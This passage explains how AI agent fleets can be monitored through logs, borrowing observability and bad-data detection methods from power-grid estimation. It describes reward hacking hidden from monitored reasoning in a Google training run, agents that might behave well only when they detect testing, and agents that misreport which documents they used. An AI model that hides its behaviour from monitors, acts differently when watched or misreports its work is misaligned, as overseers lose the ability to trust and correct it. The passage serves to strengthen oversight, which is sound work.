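Engineers can also check observability from a map of the network, without any arithmetic. Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*, credit Clements, Krumpholz and Davis with the key contributions to observability analysis. Their 1980 theorem uses spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects every bus without forming a loop. As *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) states the theorem, a network is observable if and only if it has a spanning tree to which an engineer can assign meters under these rules:

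- Each line in the tree gets a different meter.
- A line with its own flow meter gets that meter.
- A line without one gets the meter that measures the net power at one of its two ends.

In the ring of three buses from the previous section, a flow meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 and a net-power meter at bus 3 are enough to determine the state. The tree consists of lines 1–2 and 2–3. The flow meter gives the angle at bus 2. The net-power meter measures the sum of the flows between bus 3 and its two neighbours. The neighbours' angles are now known, so the angle at bus 3 is the only unknown left.

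In the numerical test, rounding may turn a pivot that should be zero into a tiny number, so someone must choose how small a pivot counts as zero. Cosovic, Delalic and colleagues (2019), in *Observability Analysis for Large-Scale Power Systems Using Factor Graphs*, call sensitivity to this threshold the major drawback of the numerical methods. The spanning-tree test uses only logic, so rounding cannot affect it. But Netto and colleagues point out that a grid can pass it and still fail the numerical test, although this is rare in practice.

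The theorem does not apply directly to a fleet, because it relies on the voltage law, which agents' traffic does not obey. A different rule follows from the fleet's own equations. If every provider and every host reports its total, the totals determine the count on every route exactly when the routes contain no loop. Around a loop, adding an action to one route, subtracting one from the next and so on leaves every total unchanged, so different counts fit the same reports. If a gateway counts some of the routes, only the rest must be free of loops. The example fleet has a single loop of four routes, so a gateway count of any one of them makes the whole state observable.

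Larger fleets are much harder to cover. If 20 providers all use the same 50 hosts, only 69 of the 70 totals are independent, so gateways would have to count at least 931 of the 1,000 routes. By comparison, 117 well-placed meters are enough for the 118-bus test grid. Real fleets may be sparser: if each provider used only five hosts, and the routes still linked everyone into one network, gateways would have to count 31 of 100 routes. To run this test, a monitor needs to know which routes are possible, which it can learn from contracts and access permissions as well as from traffic.

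### Observable islands

A grid that fails the test as a whole usually has parts that pass, called observable islands, in which the available readings determine the flow on every line. The 2019 paper by Cosovic and colleagues includes a network with six buses and four meters. Two meters measure the flows on lines 1–2 and 4–5, and the other two measure the net power at buses 3 and 5. With one bus as the reference, five angles are unknown, but H has a rank of only 4.

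Buses 1 and 2 form an island because a meter measures the line between them. Buses 4, 5 and 6 form another because the flow on line 4–5 is known, so the net power at bus 5 gives the flow on line 5–6. Bus 3 has lines to buses 1, 2 and 4, but it is an island on its own because its meter supplies only one equation for two unknowns, its angles relative to the other two islands. One more reading, such as the flow on line 3–4, would join all three islands, because the equation at bus 3 would then have only one unknown.

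JuliaGrid, the open-source program by Cosovic and colleagues, finds islands in much the same way. It first joins buses whose connecting lines have flow meters. It then checks whether any net-power meters on the edges of these groups can merge two groups. An optional step checks whether the leftover meters allow more mergers.

Similarly, a fleet's logs can determine the traffic on some routes but not others. A route is determined if it belongs to no loop of uncounted routes. Suppose a third provider, C, joined the example fleet and its agents worked only on host Q. C's total would equal the traffic from C to Q, while the original four routes would remain undetermined. A monitor could therefore publish figures for some providers and withhold them for others.

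### Questions that the totals can still answer

A count that the logs don't determine still has limits, because no route can carry a negative number of actions. In the example fleet, the count from A to P can't fall below zero, and it can rise only until the count from B to P reaches zero. It therefore lies between 0 and 90 thousand, allowing for small errors in the logs.

In a fleet with two providers and two hosts, the number of actions that provider A sends to host P is at most the smaller of A's total and P's total, and at least the sum of those two totals minus the fleet's total. These limits are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. If host P had carried out 150,000 of the 200,000 actions, at least 50,000 of them would have come from A, because B sent only 100,000.

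The totals determine some combinations of the unknowns exactly, even though they don't determine any single unknown. For example, each swap raises both A to P and B to Q by one, so A to P minus B to Q stays the same. The monitor can calculate this difference by subtracting B's total from P's total, which gives 90 − 100 = −10 thousand. In general, the totals determine a combination if its coefficients, multiplied by the corresponding entries of the swap, (+1, −1, −1, +1), add up to zero.

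| Question | Answer from the four totals | True value |
|---|---|---|
| All actions in the fleet | 200 thousand | 200 thousand |
| A to P minus B to Q | −10 thousand | −10 thousand |
| A to Q minus B to P | 10 thousand | 10 thousand |
| A to P | 0 to 90 thousand | 60 thousand |
| A to P plus B to Q | 10 to 190 thousand | 130 thousand |
| A's share of the actions on host P | 0% to 100% | 67% |

Statisticians call a combination of unknowns an estimable function if the data determine its value. Suppose a model of a drug trial describes each patient's result as a baseline plus the effect of one of two drugs. The data cannot separate the baseline from the effects, since raising the baseline by one and lowering both effects by one changes no prediction. But the difference between the drugs, which the trial is meant to measure, is estimable. The fleet's difference of −10 thousand is also quite precise,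 with a standard error of 1,000 actions. Least squares calculates it by averaging P's total minus B's and A's total minus Q's.

Control engineers have developed the same idea for systems that change over time. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, call a system functionally observable if its sensors determine the quantities that someone wants to know, whether or not they determine the rest. For a single set of readings, this holds when adding the wanted combination to H as an extra row does not raise H's rank. In one of their examples, which has ten variables and two sensors, the readings determine the tenth variable but not the whole state. The estimator needs to track only two quantities to follow that variable.

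Montanari and colleagues also look for the fewest sensors that would determine a given target. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large networks, but their algorithm gets close to it. They use the approach to detect fake measurements in power grids and to estimate infection rates in areas with little testing.

A monitor of AI systems could work in the same order, choosing the question first and then asking for the logs that would answer it. The four totals show whether the fleet's activity has doubled, but they can't be used to trace a surge of harmful actions on host P to a provider, because A's share of the traffic there could be anything. A single gateway count of the route from A to P would help more with that than greater accuracy in all four totals.

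### Full rank and accuracy

If H has full rank, exactly one state fits the readings best, but that state may be far from the true one. In the previous section's example, two model versions misbehave at rates of 1% and 3%, and the second handles 30,000 of 100,000 actions. Even if the monitor knows both rates exactly, the number of bad actions varies by about 40 by chance. An error of 40 shifts the estimate of the second version's traffic by 2,000 actions, which is tolerable. If the rates were 1% and 1.1%, the number would vary by about 32, and an error of 32 would shift the estimate by 32,000 actions, more than the second version's entire traffic.

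H has rank 2 in both cases and would lose rank only if the two rates were identical. Engineers call nearly dependent equations ill-conditioned. Netto and colleagues therefore define numerical observability as full rank and good conditioning.

Local distribution grids, which carry power from substations to customers, have few meters, so operators use forecasts of customers' demand as pseudo-measurements. Zhou and colleagues prove that forecasts for every customer are enough to make such a grid fully observable, and they add that this assumes no new information. The forecasts are much less accurate than the meters, so they get far less weight, and such large differences in weight can make the standard calculation inaccurate. Passing the rank test also means little without the standard errors, because a fleet monitor could pass it by entering a guess for the traffic from A to P. If the guess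 had a standard error of 20,000 actions, so would the resulting estimate for that route.

### What agents read without leaving a record

The calculations so far assume that an event on a route reaches every log that covers the route. But agents also do things that no network log records. Khan (2026) measured one such gap in S-Bus, software that sits between a group of agents and the documents they share. Each agent writes its own document and reads the others'. S-Bus logs every request for a document so it can stop an agent from saving work based on an outdated copy. However, an agent can also reuse a document it fetched earlier that is still in its conversation history, which sends nothing over the network.

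Khan ran four agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini, on 21 programming tasks. Khan ran each task five times, with 20 steps per run, which gave 8,400 records, each covering one agent at one step. For each record, software compared the documents the agent had requested with those its output mentioned by name. Of the 128,622 reads counted this way, 73.9% were invisible at the network layer. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across task types.

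This figure counts mentions, but an agent may mention a document that had no effect on its work, or use one without mentioning it. Khan treats the result as a lower bound because it misses the unmentioned uses, but mentions of documents that had no effect inflate it. The gap also depends on how the system works. In another experiment, a single agent fetched every document at every step, and only 7.4% of reads were hidden.

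Coverage is much higher over a whole run. In Khan's follow-up with 16,800 records, 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using appeared somewhere in the log of the session so far. Agents had requested 44.3% of the documents in the same step and nearly all the rest in earlier steps. But the agents' reports were unreliable. In a check of 400 step-document pairs, an AI judge rejected 32% of the claimed uses and a human annotator rejected 49%.

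Khan's conclusion that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads does not follow, because false claims inflate the number of reads in the log as well as the number reported. If 1,000 reported reads include 510 genuine ones, and only 2 of the 1,000 are missing from the log, then the log contains at least 508 of the 510. The main uncertainty is about documents that agents used but did not report, which this comparison cannot reveal.

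Both coverage figures can be right because they measure different things. The session log nearly determines which documents an agent had seen by a given step, but not which of them it was using. Tracing how a malicious instruction spread from one agent to another would require knowing which documents were used, and the network log could provide only a list of candidates. The agents' text helps somewhat. Khan found that a keyword search recovered 7% of the reported uses, while AI models that read the agents' output recovered 59% to 77%, depending on the model.

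Scattered logs widen the gap. Khan warns that if two systems like S-Bus run side by side, neither logs the reads that cross from one to the other. Counts of actions on tool hosts don't have this particular problem, because an action has to reach the host to have any effect there.

### What a series of readings adds

Readings from several hours can sometimes determine a state that readings from one hour cannot. Kálmán introduced this sense of observability, called dynamic observability, and it requires a known law for how the state changes from one hour to the next. If the law multiplies the state by a matrix M every hour, then the readings depend on the initial state through H in the first hour, HM in the second, HM² in the third, and so on. Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix. If this matrix has full column rank, the readings determine the initial state. With n unknowns,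 the stack can stop at HMⁿ⁻¹, because later rows don't increase the rank.

Collecting more hours of logs does not by itself determine the state of the example fleet. If the four route counts stay constant, each hour repeats the same equations and the rank stays at 3. If they change freely, each hour adds four unknowns but only three independent equations.

The logs can determine the shares in an intermediate case, where each provider's total varies but the share it sends to each host stays the same. In the first hour, A and B each send 100 thousand actions and P receives 90 thousand. Suppose that in the second hour A sends 150 thousand, B still sends 100 thousand and P receives 120 thousand. A's extra 50 thousand actions added 30 thousand to P's total, so A sends 60% of its actions to P and B sends 30%, which are the true shares. With the usual log errors, the standard error of A's share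 is about two percentage points. The method works only if the mix of providers changes, so the second hour would not have helped separate the shares if both providers had grown by half.

It also depends heavily on the shares staying constant. If A's share had drifted from 60% to 65% between the two hours, P would have received 127.5 thousand actions, and the same calculation would give 75% for A and 15% for B. A drift of five points causes an error of 10 to 15 points, and the wrong figures still fit both hours. A third hour with a different mix could expose the mistake.

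A more dependable law is that the number of running copies of an agent equals the number an hour ago, plus those started since, minus those stopped. Complete logs of starts and stops determine every change in this number but not the number itself, because the logs would be the same if 500 more copies had been running the whole time. If the number is known at one moment, such as a full restart, the logs determine it for the whole period.

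Grids have richer laws, because physical equations describe how generators speed up and slow down. Kandivalasa and Netto (2025) show in *Graph approach for observability analysis in power system dynamic state estimation* that observability depends on which variables influence which. In a four-variable example, following one variable over time determines all the others, because they affect it directly or indirectly. Another variable depends only on itself, so following it reveals nothing about the others. Their test, which looks for these dependencies on a graph, took less than five seconds for a model with 21 variables, while an established algebraic method took about two hours.

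Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) apply the same theory to an AI agent in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*. They trained a neural network to keep a simulated aircraft near a target, and a separate estimator estimated the aircraft's position and velocity from the steering commands alone. When the aircraft circles the target at a constant turn, the steering command is the same at every point of the circle, so the commands are not enough to determine where on the circle the aircraft is.

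The researchers then trained a second network that was also rewarded when the estimator was accurate. The aircraft still flew roughly in a circle, and its commands at any single moment did not determine the full state. In the test flight they analysed, about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits, were enough. Across 14,500 simulated flights per network, the average position error at the end was 12 metres, compared with 274 metres for the original network. The original network's estimates were wildly wrong in about a third of flights, and without those flights its average error was 22 metres. With the second network, the aircraft did its main job about 1% less well.

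If this worked for language-model agents, providers could train them to be easier to monitor. But the estimator was given three things that a fleet monitor lacks: the laws of the aircraft's motion, a copy of the trained network, and a rough initial estimate of the aircraft's position.

### Could logs ever determine an intention?

Position and velocity are hidden states with an agreed definition. People monitoring an agent would also like to know what it intends, but it is less clear that different intentions must leave different records. Kandivalasa and Netto use a standard definition in which two states are indistinguishable if they produce identical outputs over a period for every input the system could receive. A single input that produces different outputs is therefore enough to tell them apart.

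An agent that never leaks data and one that would leak data if it found a file of passwords can produce identical logs as long as neither finds such a file. A monitor could collect those logs for years without learning which agent is which, but planting a file would reveal the difference. Experiments can therefore distinguish between agents when logs of ordinary traffic can't, which is why researchers at the UK AI Security Institute varied the conditions in their test environments instead of waiting for those conditions to occur. However, an agent that leaks data only when it believes nobody is testing it would pass the planted-file test if it recognised the file as a plant.

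In *AI Space Physics*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a more general counting argument. If an observer receives at most R bits per step, there are at most 2^(Rt) different records after t steps. If the number of possible hidden states grows faster than that, some states must eventually share a record. With one bit per step, ten steps allow 1,024 different records. If each step could also take the agent to any of four new conditions, there would be more than a million possible states, about 1,000 for every record. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that overseers should control what crosses the boundary between an AI system and the outside world rather than rely on reconstructing what happens inside.

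The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the number of possible states grows faster than the observer's capacity. An agent with a fixed amount of memory has a fixed number of possible states, and a long enough record could in principle have more possible values than that. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their result weakens if the number of states stops growing or if the observer's capacity keeps up.

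The argument also concerns the complete hidden state, which a monitor rarely needs. Thousands of states that share a record may differ only in the wording of a discarded draft. Under functional observability, the record determines an intention if every state that fits the record involves that same intention, even if the states differ in other ways. Counting the states cannot establish this. In the password file example, two states with different intentions fit the record, which is enough to leave the intention undetermined.

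A more basic obstacle is that the rank test needs a measurement matrix, and nobody has one for intentions. A researcher can construct one by defining a disposition in terms of behaviour, such as the rate at which a model leaks data in a specified set of situations. With enough trials in each situation, the records would determine that rate, but it would describe only what the model does in those situations, not why.

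## Missing logs: substitutes, added records and silence

When the rank test fails, grid engineers can install a meter or replace the missing reading with a pseudo-measurement, such as a forecast. Either option adds an entry to z and a row to H, but the pseudo-measurement has a larger variance.

Operators of local distribution grids, which have few meters, forecast each customer's demand from past consumption. The larger test grid that Zhou and colleagues use has about 4,500 nodes, but only 1,335 have customers. The power drawn at the others is exactly zero, so the estimator has more than 3,000 exact values that require no meters. Zhou and colleagues also restrict each load to a plausible range, such as zero to twice its normal peak. If a customer gets a smart meter that reports in real time, the operator can keep the same equations and give that customer's load more weight.

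Forecasts become useful when a few accurate meters correct them. Suppose an operator forecasts that two customers will draw 3 and 5 kilowatts, each with a standard error of 2, and an accurate meter on the line that feeds them both reads 10. Weighted least squares raises the estimates to 4 and 6, and the standard error of each falls from 2 to 1.4. The operator needs the forecasts only to divide the metered total between the two customers.

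### A survey figure for the fleet

In the example fleet, the totals from providers A and B and hosts P and Q are not enough to determine the traffic on the four routes. Suppose a customer survey gives an estimate of 50 thousand actions an hour from A to P, with a standard error of 15 thousand. The monitor adds this estimate to the four totals, which gives H full rank.

The estimate for A to P is the survey figure, 50 thousand, with a standard error of 15 thousand. Subtraction then gives 50 thousand from A to Q, 40 thousand from B to P and 60 thousand from B to Q. All four estimates are wrong by 10 thousand, even though every residual is zero.

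A survey figure of 30 or 80 thousand would have fitted the totals just as well. Only a figure below 0 or above 90 thousand would conflict with them, because it would make the count on some route negative. The totals can't be used to check the survey's standard error either. If the people who ran the survey had wrongly put that error at 2 thousand, the estimator would have given 50 thousand with an error of 2 thousand, and the residuals would still have been zero.

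Several independent assumptions are better than one. If each of the four routes had its own survey, with an error of 15 thousand, the monitor could derive A to P from each survey, for instance by subtracting the figure for A to Q from A's total. Averaging the four results would halve the error to about 7.5 thousand, and contradictory surveys would leave residuals. But four figures from one outdated survey could all be wrong for the same reason.

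In the estimate, a true count differs from a survey figure only in its accuracy. If a gateway reports 60 thousand for A to P with an error of 1 thousand, and the monitor keeps the survey figure as well, the gateway's count gets 225 times the survey figure's weight and the estimate becomes 59.96 thousand. The monitor therefore doesn't need to delete a pseudo-measurement when a real log arrives.

### Which record to add

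Engineers try to place new meters where they will add the most information. Giannakis and colleagues mention that carefully placing phasor measurement units, the GPS-synchronized devices that measure angles, can improve observability and accuracy and help diagnose bad data. Two of these units can join observable islands that no metered line connects. In the six-bus network described earlier, a unit in each of the two larger islands would give the angle between them. The remaining bus would then have only one unknown, which its existing meter could determine.

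A fleet monitor can rank candidate logs before requesting any. A new log helps only if its reading changes when one of A's actions moves from Q to P and one of B's moves from P to Q, because that swap can't be detected from the four totals. Among the logs that pass this test, the monitor can calculate which would leave the smallest error in the quantity being estimated, here the traffic from A to P.

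| Candidate | Does a swap change it? | Standard error of A to P (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate log of A's total | No | Still undetermined |
| A cloud host's count of all the fleet's actions | No | Still undetermined |
| The survey figure | Yes | 15 |
| A's share from last month, 60% give or take five points | Yes | 5 |
| A random 1% of P's actions, labelled by provider | Yes | 1.5 |
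| A gateway count of A to P | Yes | 1 |
| A gateway's combined count of A to P and B to Q | Yes | 0.7 |

The combined count works best, although it doesn't separate the two routes. Each swap adds one action to each route, so the combined count rises by two, which makes the swap easier to detect than it would be from a single route's count. The totals already determine the difference between the two routes, so adding their sum is enough to calculate both.

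The random sample is nearly as good as a full count. About 600 of its roughly 900 actions come from A, and chance variation in that share is about 1.6 percentage points. A host unwilling to label its whole log could therefore answer the question by labelling a small random sample of it.

Labels at the hosts matter even more in a large fleet, such as the one where 20 providers all use the same 50 hosts and gateways would have to count 931 routes. A host that labels each action by provider supplies 20 route counts at once. If 49 of the 50 hosts did so, subtracting each provider's counts at those hosts from its total would give its traffic to the last host.

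### What would supply the labels

To split its total by provider, a tool host would need to know which customer account made each request, which agent acted, and whose model that agent was running.

Large cloud companies have begun to give agents identifiers. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes the agent platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as having proprietary identity systems. It treats how an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another as an unsolved problem. One proposal would assign each agent an identifier that no single company controls, and signed credentials that other platforms can check. Until something like this is in use, a host that serves agents from several clouds would have to recognise several kinds of identifier, and some agents would have none.

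Trace context goes further by linking individual records. The first service to handle a request generates a random identifier and passes it on with every later call. Each service writes the identifier in its own log. If provider A and host P both log it, a monitor can match A's record of a requested action to P's record of the same action. The monitor can then count the actions on that route directly and find requests that never arrived and actions that P logged twice.

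To join the records, the monitor also needs the logs to describe events in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting software telemetry, has conventions for generative AI. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) explains that under these conventions each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, meaning one timed step of a trace, while token use and duration become metrics. A shared definition of a tool call would remove some disagreements between logs, but a call that the agent retries might still produce two spans and only one action at the host.

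Siddharth and colleagues built a group of agents at IBM that help engineers query and chart monitoring data. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls through software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes a separate log, so an engineer has to join the logs afterwards to follow a request from one agent to another. They write that passing trace context between the agents would let engineers follow requests directly, and that the protocol the agents already use could carry it. Since trace context doesn't yet pass between agents within this one company's system, a monitor shouldn't count on finding it across organisations.

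The protocols have spread quickly. Dey and Viradecha report that Agent2Agent, the protocol in IBM's system, reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and has the support of more than 150 organisations. They also report more than 110 million monthly downloads of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. These figures don't show how many requests carry an identifier that the receiving host logs.

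An identifier is also of little use once the log is gone. Dey and Viradecha audited Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Agentverse gives every agent it hosts a cryptographic address, but it keeps their logs only for a rolling window and has no way to search them. At IBM, one agent recommends which traces to delete, because storing them all is expensive.

### Records that are missing for a reason

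Suppose host P asks for a provider label on every action, and 80% of its 90 thousand actions arrive with one: 48 thousand from A and 24 thousand from B. If the other 18 thousand lost their labels by chance, two thirds of them probably came from A, and the best estimate for A to P is 60 thousand. But P could receive the same labelled actions if one provider's agents left their labels off more often than the other's. The true figure could be as high as 66 thousand if A's agents did so more often, and would be 48 thousand if only B's agents did.

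Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a record is missing, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Records are missing completely at random if each has the same chance of being lost, as when a server drops batches regardless of their content. They are called, somewhat misleadingly, missing at random if the chance depends only on things the analyst can still see. For example, B may lose more records than A, but regardless of their content. The analyst can correct for this by giving each of B's surviving records more weight. Missingness is informative if the chance still depends on the missing content after accounting for what the analyst can see.

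Informative missingness is especially damaging when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose 200 of the fleet's 200 thousand actions are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. If a fault destroys half of all records at random, about 100 harmful actions remain among 100 thousand, and the rate is still about 0.1%. Suppose instead that customers with 10% of the traffic have contracts that forbid storing their content, and account for half of the harmful actions. The surviving records then contain 100 harmful actions among 180 thousand, or 0.056%. The monitor has lost far fewer records than in the first case, but its estimate is little more than half the true rate.

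The general relation uses odds, meaning the number of harmful actions divided by the number of harmless ones:

observed odds = true odds × (share of harmful records kept / share of harmless records kept)

The surviving records determine only the left side, the observed odds. A low true rate with records lost evenly can give the same observed odds as a high true rate with selective losses, so this is another state that the logs leave undetermined, even with more months of the same records.

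Without any assumption about the missing 20 thousand actions, anywhere from none to all of them could be harmful. The fleet's rate of harmful actions could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 10.05%, and that upper limit is too high to be useful. A small random audit would narrow the range sharply. If the customers let an auditor examine a random 2,000 of the missing actions, the auditor would find about 10 harmful ones, give or take 3. Scaled up to all 20 thousand, that gives an estimate of 100 harmful actions, with a standard error of about 30. Survey researchers use the same approach when they follow up a random sample of the people who did not reply.

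AI records go missing for several reasons that could be informative. The simplest case is a zero-retention contract, under which the provider or cloud host keeps no content but usually still counts requests for billing. A monitor can use those counts to estimate how much these customers use AI, but not how often the use is harmful. Misuse could be more or less common among them than among other customers, since a hospital may choose zero retention to protect patients and a fraudster may choose it to avoid discovery. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of misuse rates with and without such contracts.

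Retention rules can also bias an estimate upwards. Anthropic can keep flagged content long after it has deleted ordinary traffic, so a monitor that calculated the misuse rate from old records would greatly overstate it.

When a company runs a model on its own machines, such as a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no provider's log. If the monitor knows that such traffic exists, it can add it to the state and calculate its total by subtracting the other providers' totals from the hosts' totals. But the monitor then loses its only consistency check, because the hosts' and providers' totals no longer have to match. Of the causes of missing records, private use is the most likely to be informative, since someone who wants to avoid a provider's misuse filters has a clear reason to run the model privately.

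### When the model leaves something out

A complete log can still omit the important fact, because the model may not mention it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google was penalising reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

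Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

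A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have got the trend backwards. If it had estimated the number of hacks from the frequency of those terms, calibrated at the start of the run, it would have reported 39 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The real number was 126, if the features of the solutions track it. Reading every transcript and counting the hacks that the model mentioned at all would have been more accurate, but that count would still have dropped from 89 to 80.

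In the measurement model, pressure on the record itself changed the coefficient that links hacks to mentions. Google could see this because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions, that did not depend on what the model wrote. A fleet monitor has a similar pair of measures when it can compare an agent's transcript with a tool host's record of what the agent did.

The episode happened in training. Reading the logs of a deployed model with fixed weights does not teach it to hide things, but the next version could learn to if the provider trains it to avoid the monitor's flags. The number of flags may then fall because the behaviour has become rarer or because the model has stopped writing about it.

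### Proving that nothing happened

An empty search result is ambiguous even when nobody has a motive to hide anything. If a host's log shows no deleted files, it may be that no agent deleted any or that the logger was down. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to tell these cases apart. He and Yu designed it for telemetry that AI agents read when they diagnose faults in cloud software. That telemetry does not record the agents' own reasoning, but a tool host could apply the technique to its log of agents' actions.

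The system that produces the records numbers them consecutively and signs them in batches. Each batch also contains a hash of the one before it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Removing a batch from the middle therefore breaks the chain. Removing the most recent batches would not, so the collector regularly stores the latest number in a separate place. He and Yu treat the records for a period as complete if they meet five conditions:

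1. Every batch has a valid signature.
2. The chain of hashes is unbroken.
3. No number is missing from the sequence.
4. The definition of the record format is available and matches its own hash.
5. The highest number agrees with the separately stored one.

He and Yu prove that if all five conditions hold and an exact search finds no matching event, the trusted instruments observed and accepted no such event in that period. If any condition fails, the software reports a gap, a truncation or tampering instead of an empty result. In their tests, it detected all 500 deliberate alterations of stored records. The protection adds about 0.7 bytes to records that average 18 bytes, so the extra storage is not much of an obstacle.

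Numbering records would also improve the fleet's counts. Suppose host P carries out 90,000 actions and 1,000 of its records get lost on the way to the monitor. If the records aren't numbered, the monitor counts 89,000 actions, with no sign of an error. Numbering would show that 1,000 records are missing, so the monitor could restore the correct total. It wouldn't show what those actions were, so anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of them could be harmful.

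The host would have to keep the individual records, not just totals. He and Yu prove that if two different sets of records could produce the same summary, that summary cannot be used to answer every yes-or-no question about the records. For example, it cannot be used to determine which of the two sets is the real one. The fleet's four totals are such a summary, since a swap leaves them unchanged.

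The guarantee covers only exact searches. A host could prove that no agent had called its delete command, but it couldn't prove in the same way that no action was harmful, because identifying harmful actions takes a classifier, which can miss some. At best, it could offer a statistical limit on the rate of harmful actions. If people check a random sample of 10,000 actions without error and find none harmful, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If they catch only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to about 0.06%.

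He and Yu also assume that the producing software is honest and that events reach it. Their proof does not cover a compromised host, a stolen signing key or an application that leaves an event out before logging begins. It also does not cover activity that nobody has instrumented. For example, P's records could be complete while an agent did the same work on another service through an employee's personal account.

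## Bad-data detection: finding the log that does not fit

A host can prove that its log is complete, and the log can still be wrong, for instance because the host records every retry as a new action. Numbering the records would not reveal this error, but a comparison with other organisations' logs might. Grid engineers make such comparisons by means of residuals. A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that the estimated state implies for it:

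r = z − Hx̂

Control-room software filters out impossible readings, such as a negative voltage magnitude, before it estimates the grid's state. It then uses residuals to find readings that look plausible but are wrong.

### What a residual contains

Nobody knows the true value of what a meter measures, so software can calculate the residual but not the meter's error, e. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023) sets out how the two are related. Weighted least squares multiplies the readings by a matrix K to get the values that the estimated state implies:

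Hx̂ = Kz, where K = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

Readings that fit some state exactly need no adjustment, so KH = H. Substituting z = Hx + e then gives

r = (I − K)(Hx + e) = (I − K)e = Se

where I is the identity matrix and S = I − K. The true state has dropped out, so the residuals depend only on the errors and on S, which the software can calculate before any readings arrive. The diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is the share of a meter's own error that appears in its residual. The estimate absorbs the rest. On the toy bus in the first section, Sᵢᵢ is one third, and an equal share of a meter's error shows up in the residual of each of the other two.

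If R is the table of the meters' variances (the inverse of W), the covariance of the residuals is Ω = SR. A sound meter's residual therefore has a standard deviation of √Ωᵢᵢ, and dividing by it gives the normalised residual:

rᵢᴺ = rᵢ / √Ωᵢᵢ

This number is also the gap between a reading and the value predicted from all the other readings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

### Two tests

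The chi-squared test looks at all the residuals together. It divides each residual by its meter's standard error, squares the results and adds them up:

J = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

If the errors are normal and independent, J follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With one more reading than unknowns, J exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the data are sound. With four more, the 5% limit is 9.49. The operator takes a larger value as a sign of bad data somewhere in the readings.

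The largest-normalised-residual test finds the reading whose normalised residual is largest in size and treats that reading as bad if the residual exceeds a threshold, usually 3. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) gives the theorem behind the test: if only one reading is bad, no other reading has a larger normalised residual. The proof is short if the ordinary noise in the other readings is negligible. An error eᵢ in reading i gives every reading j a residual of Ωⱼᵢeᵢ/σᵢ². The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so |Ωⱼᵢ| ≤ √Ωⱼⱼ√Ωᵢᵢ. Dividing the residual by √Ωⱼⱼ then shows that rⱼᴺ is at most √Ωᵢᵢ|eᵢ|/σᵢ² in size, which is the size of rᵢᴺ, so another reading's normalised residual can tie with the bad one's but can't exceed it.

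Neither test is better at detection in every case. Suppose 10,000 logs constrain 4,000 unknowns. Without faults, J averages 6,000 with a standard deviation of about 110. One log with a normalised residual of 6 adds about 36 to J, too little to stand out from chance variation, although a sound log would almost never have such a residual. But 100 faults in separate parts of the fleet, each shifting a normalised residual by 2, would add about 400 to J and almost always push it past its limit of about 6,180, even though most of those residuals would stay below 3. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* describes the same pattern in early studies of grids, where the chi-squared test often did better with several faults and normalised residuals did better with a single fault in a large network.

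### Three faults in the example fleet

In the examples below, one log is wrong and the others are exactly right, so the effect of the fault is easy to see. Counts are in thousands of actions per hour, and each log has a standard error of 1. The true counts are still 60 from A to P, 40 from A to Q, 30 from B to P and 70 from B to Q.

Suppose the monitor has five logs: the four totals and the gateway's count of the route from A to P. These determine the four routes with one log to spare. If A's total reads 108 instead of 100, the providers' totals add up to 208 and the hosts' to 200. Least squares spreads the difference evenly, so A and B get residuals of 2 and P and Q get residuals of −2. Without bad data, each total's residual would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so all four normalised residuals are 4 in size. J is 16, far above the limit of 3.84, so one of the totals is wrong, but the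 equal residuals don't show which. The monitor's estimate for A to Q is 46 instead of 40.

A fault in the gateway's count is worse. If A's total is right but the gateway reports 50 instead of 60, the estimates for all four routes are wrong by 10 and every residual is zero, as with the survey figure of 50 in the previous section.

With all eight logs, the same error in the gateway's count is easy to find:

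| Log | Reading | Estimated value | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 100 | 97.33 | 2.67 | 3.90 |
| Provider B | 100 | 100.67 | −0.67 | −0.98 |
| Host P | 90 | 87.33 | 2.67 | 3.90 |
| Host Q | 110 | 110.67 | −0.67 | −0.98 |
| Gateway, A to P | 50 | 55.33 | −5.33 | −7.30 |
| Gateway, A to Q | 40 | 42.00 | −2.00 | −2.74 |
| Gateway, B to P | 30 | 32.00 | −2.00 | −2.74 |
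| Gateway, B to Q | 70 | 68.67 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

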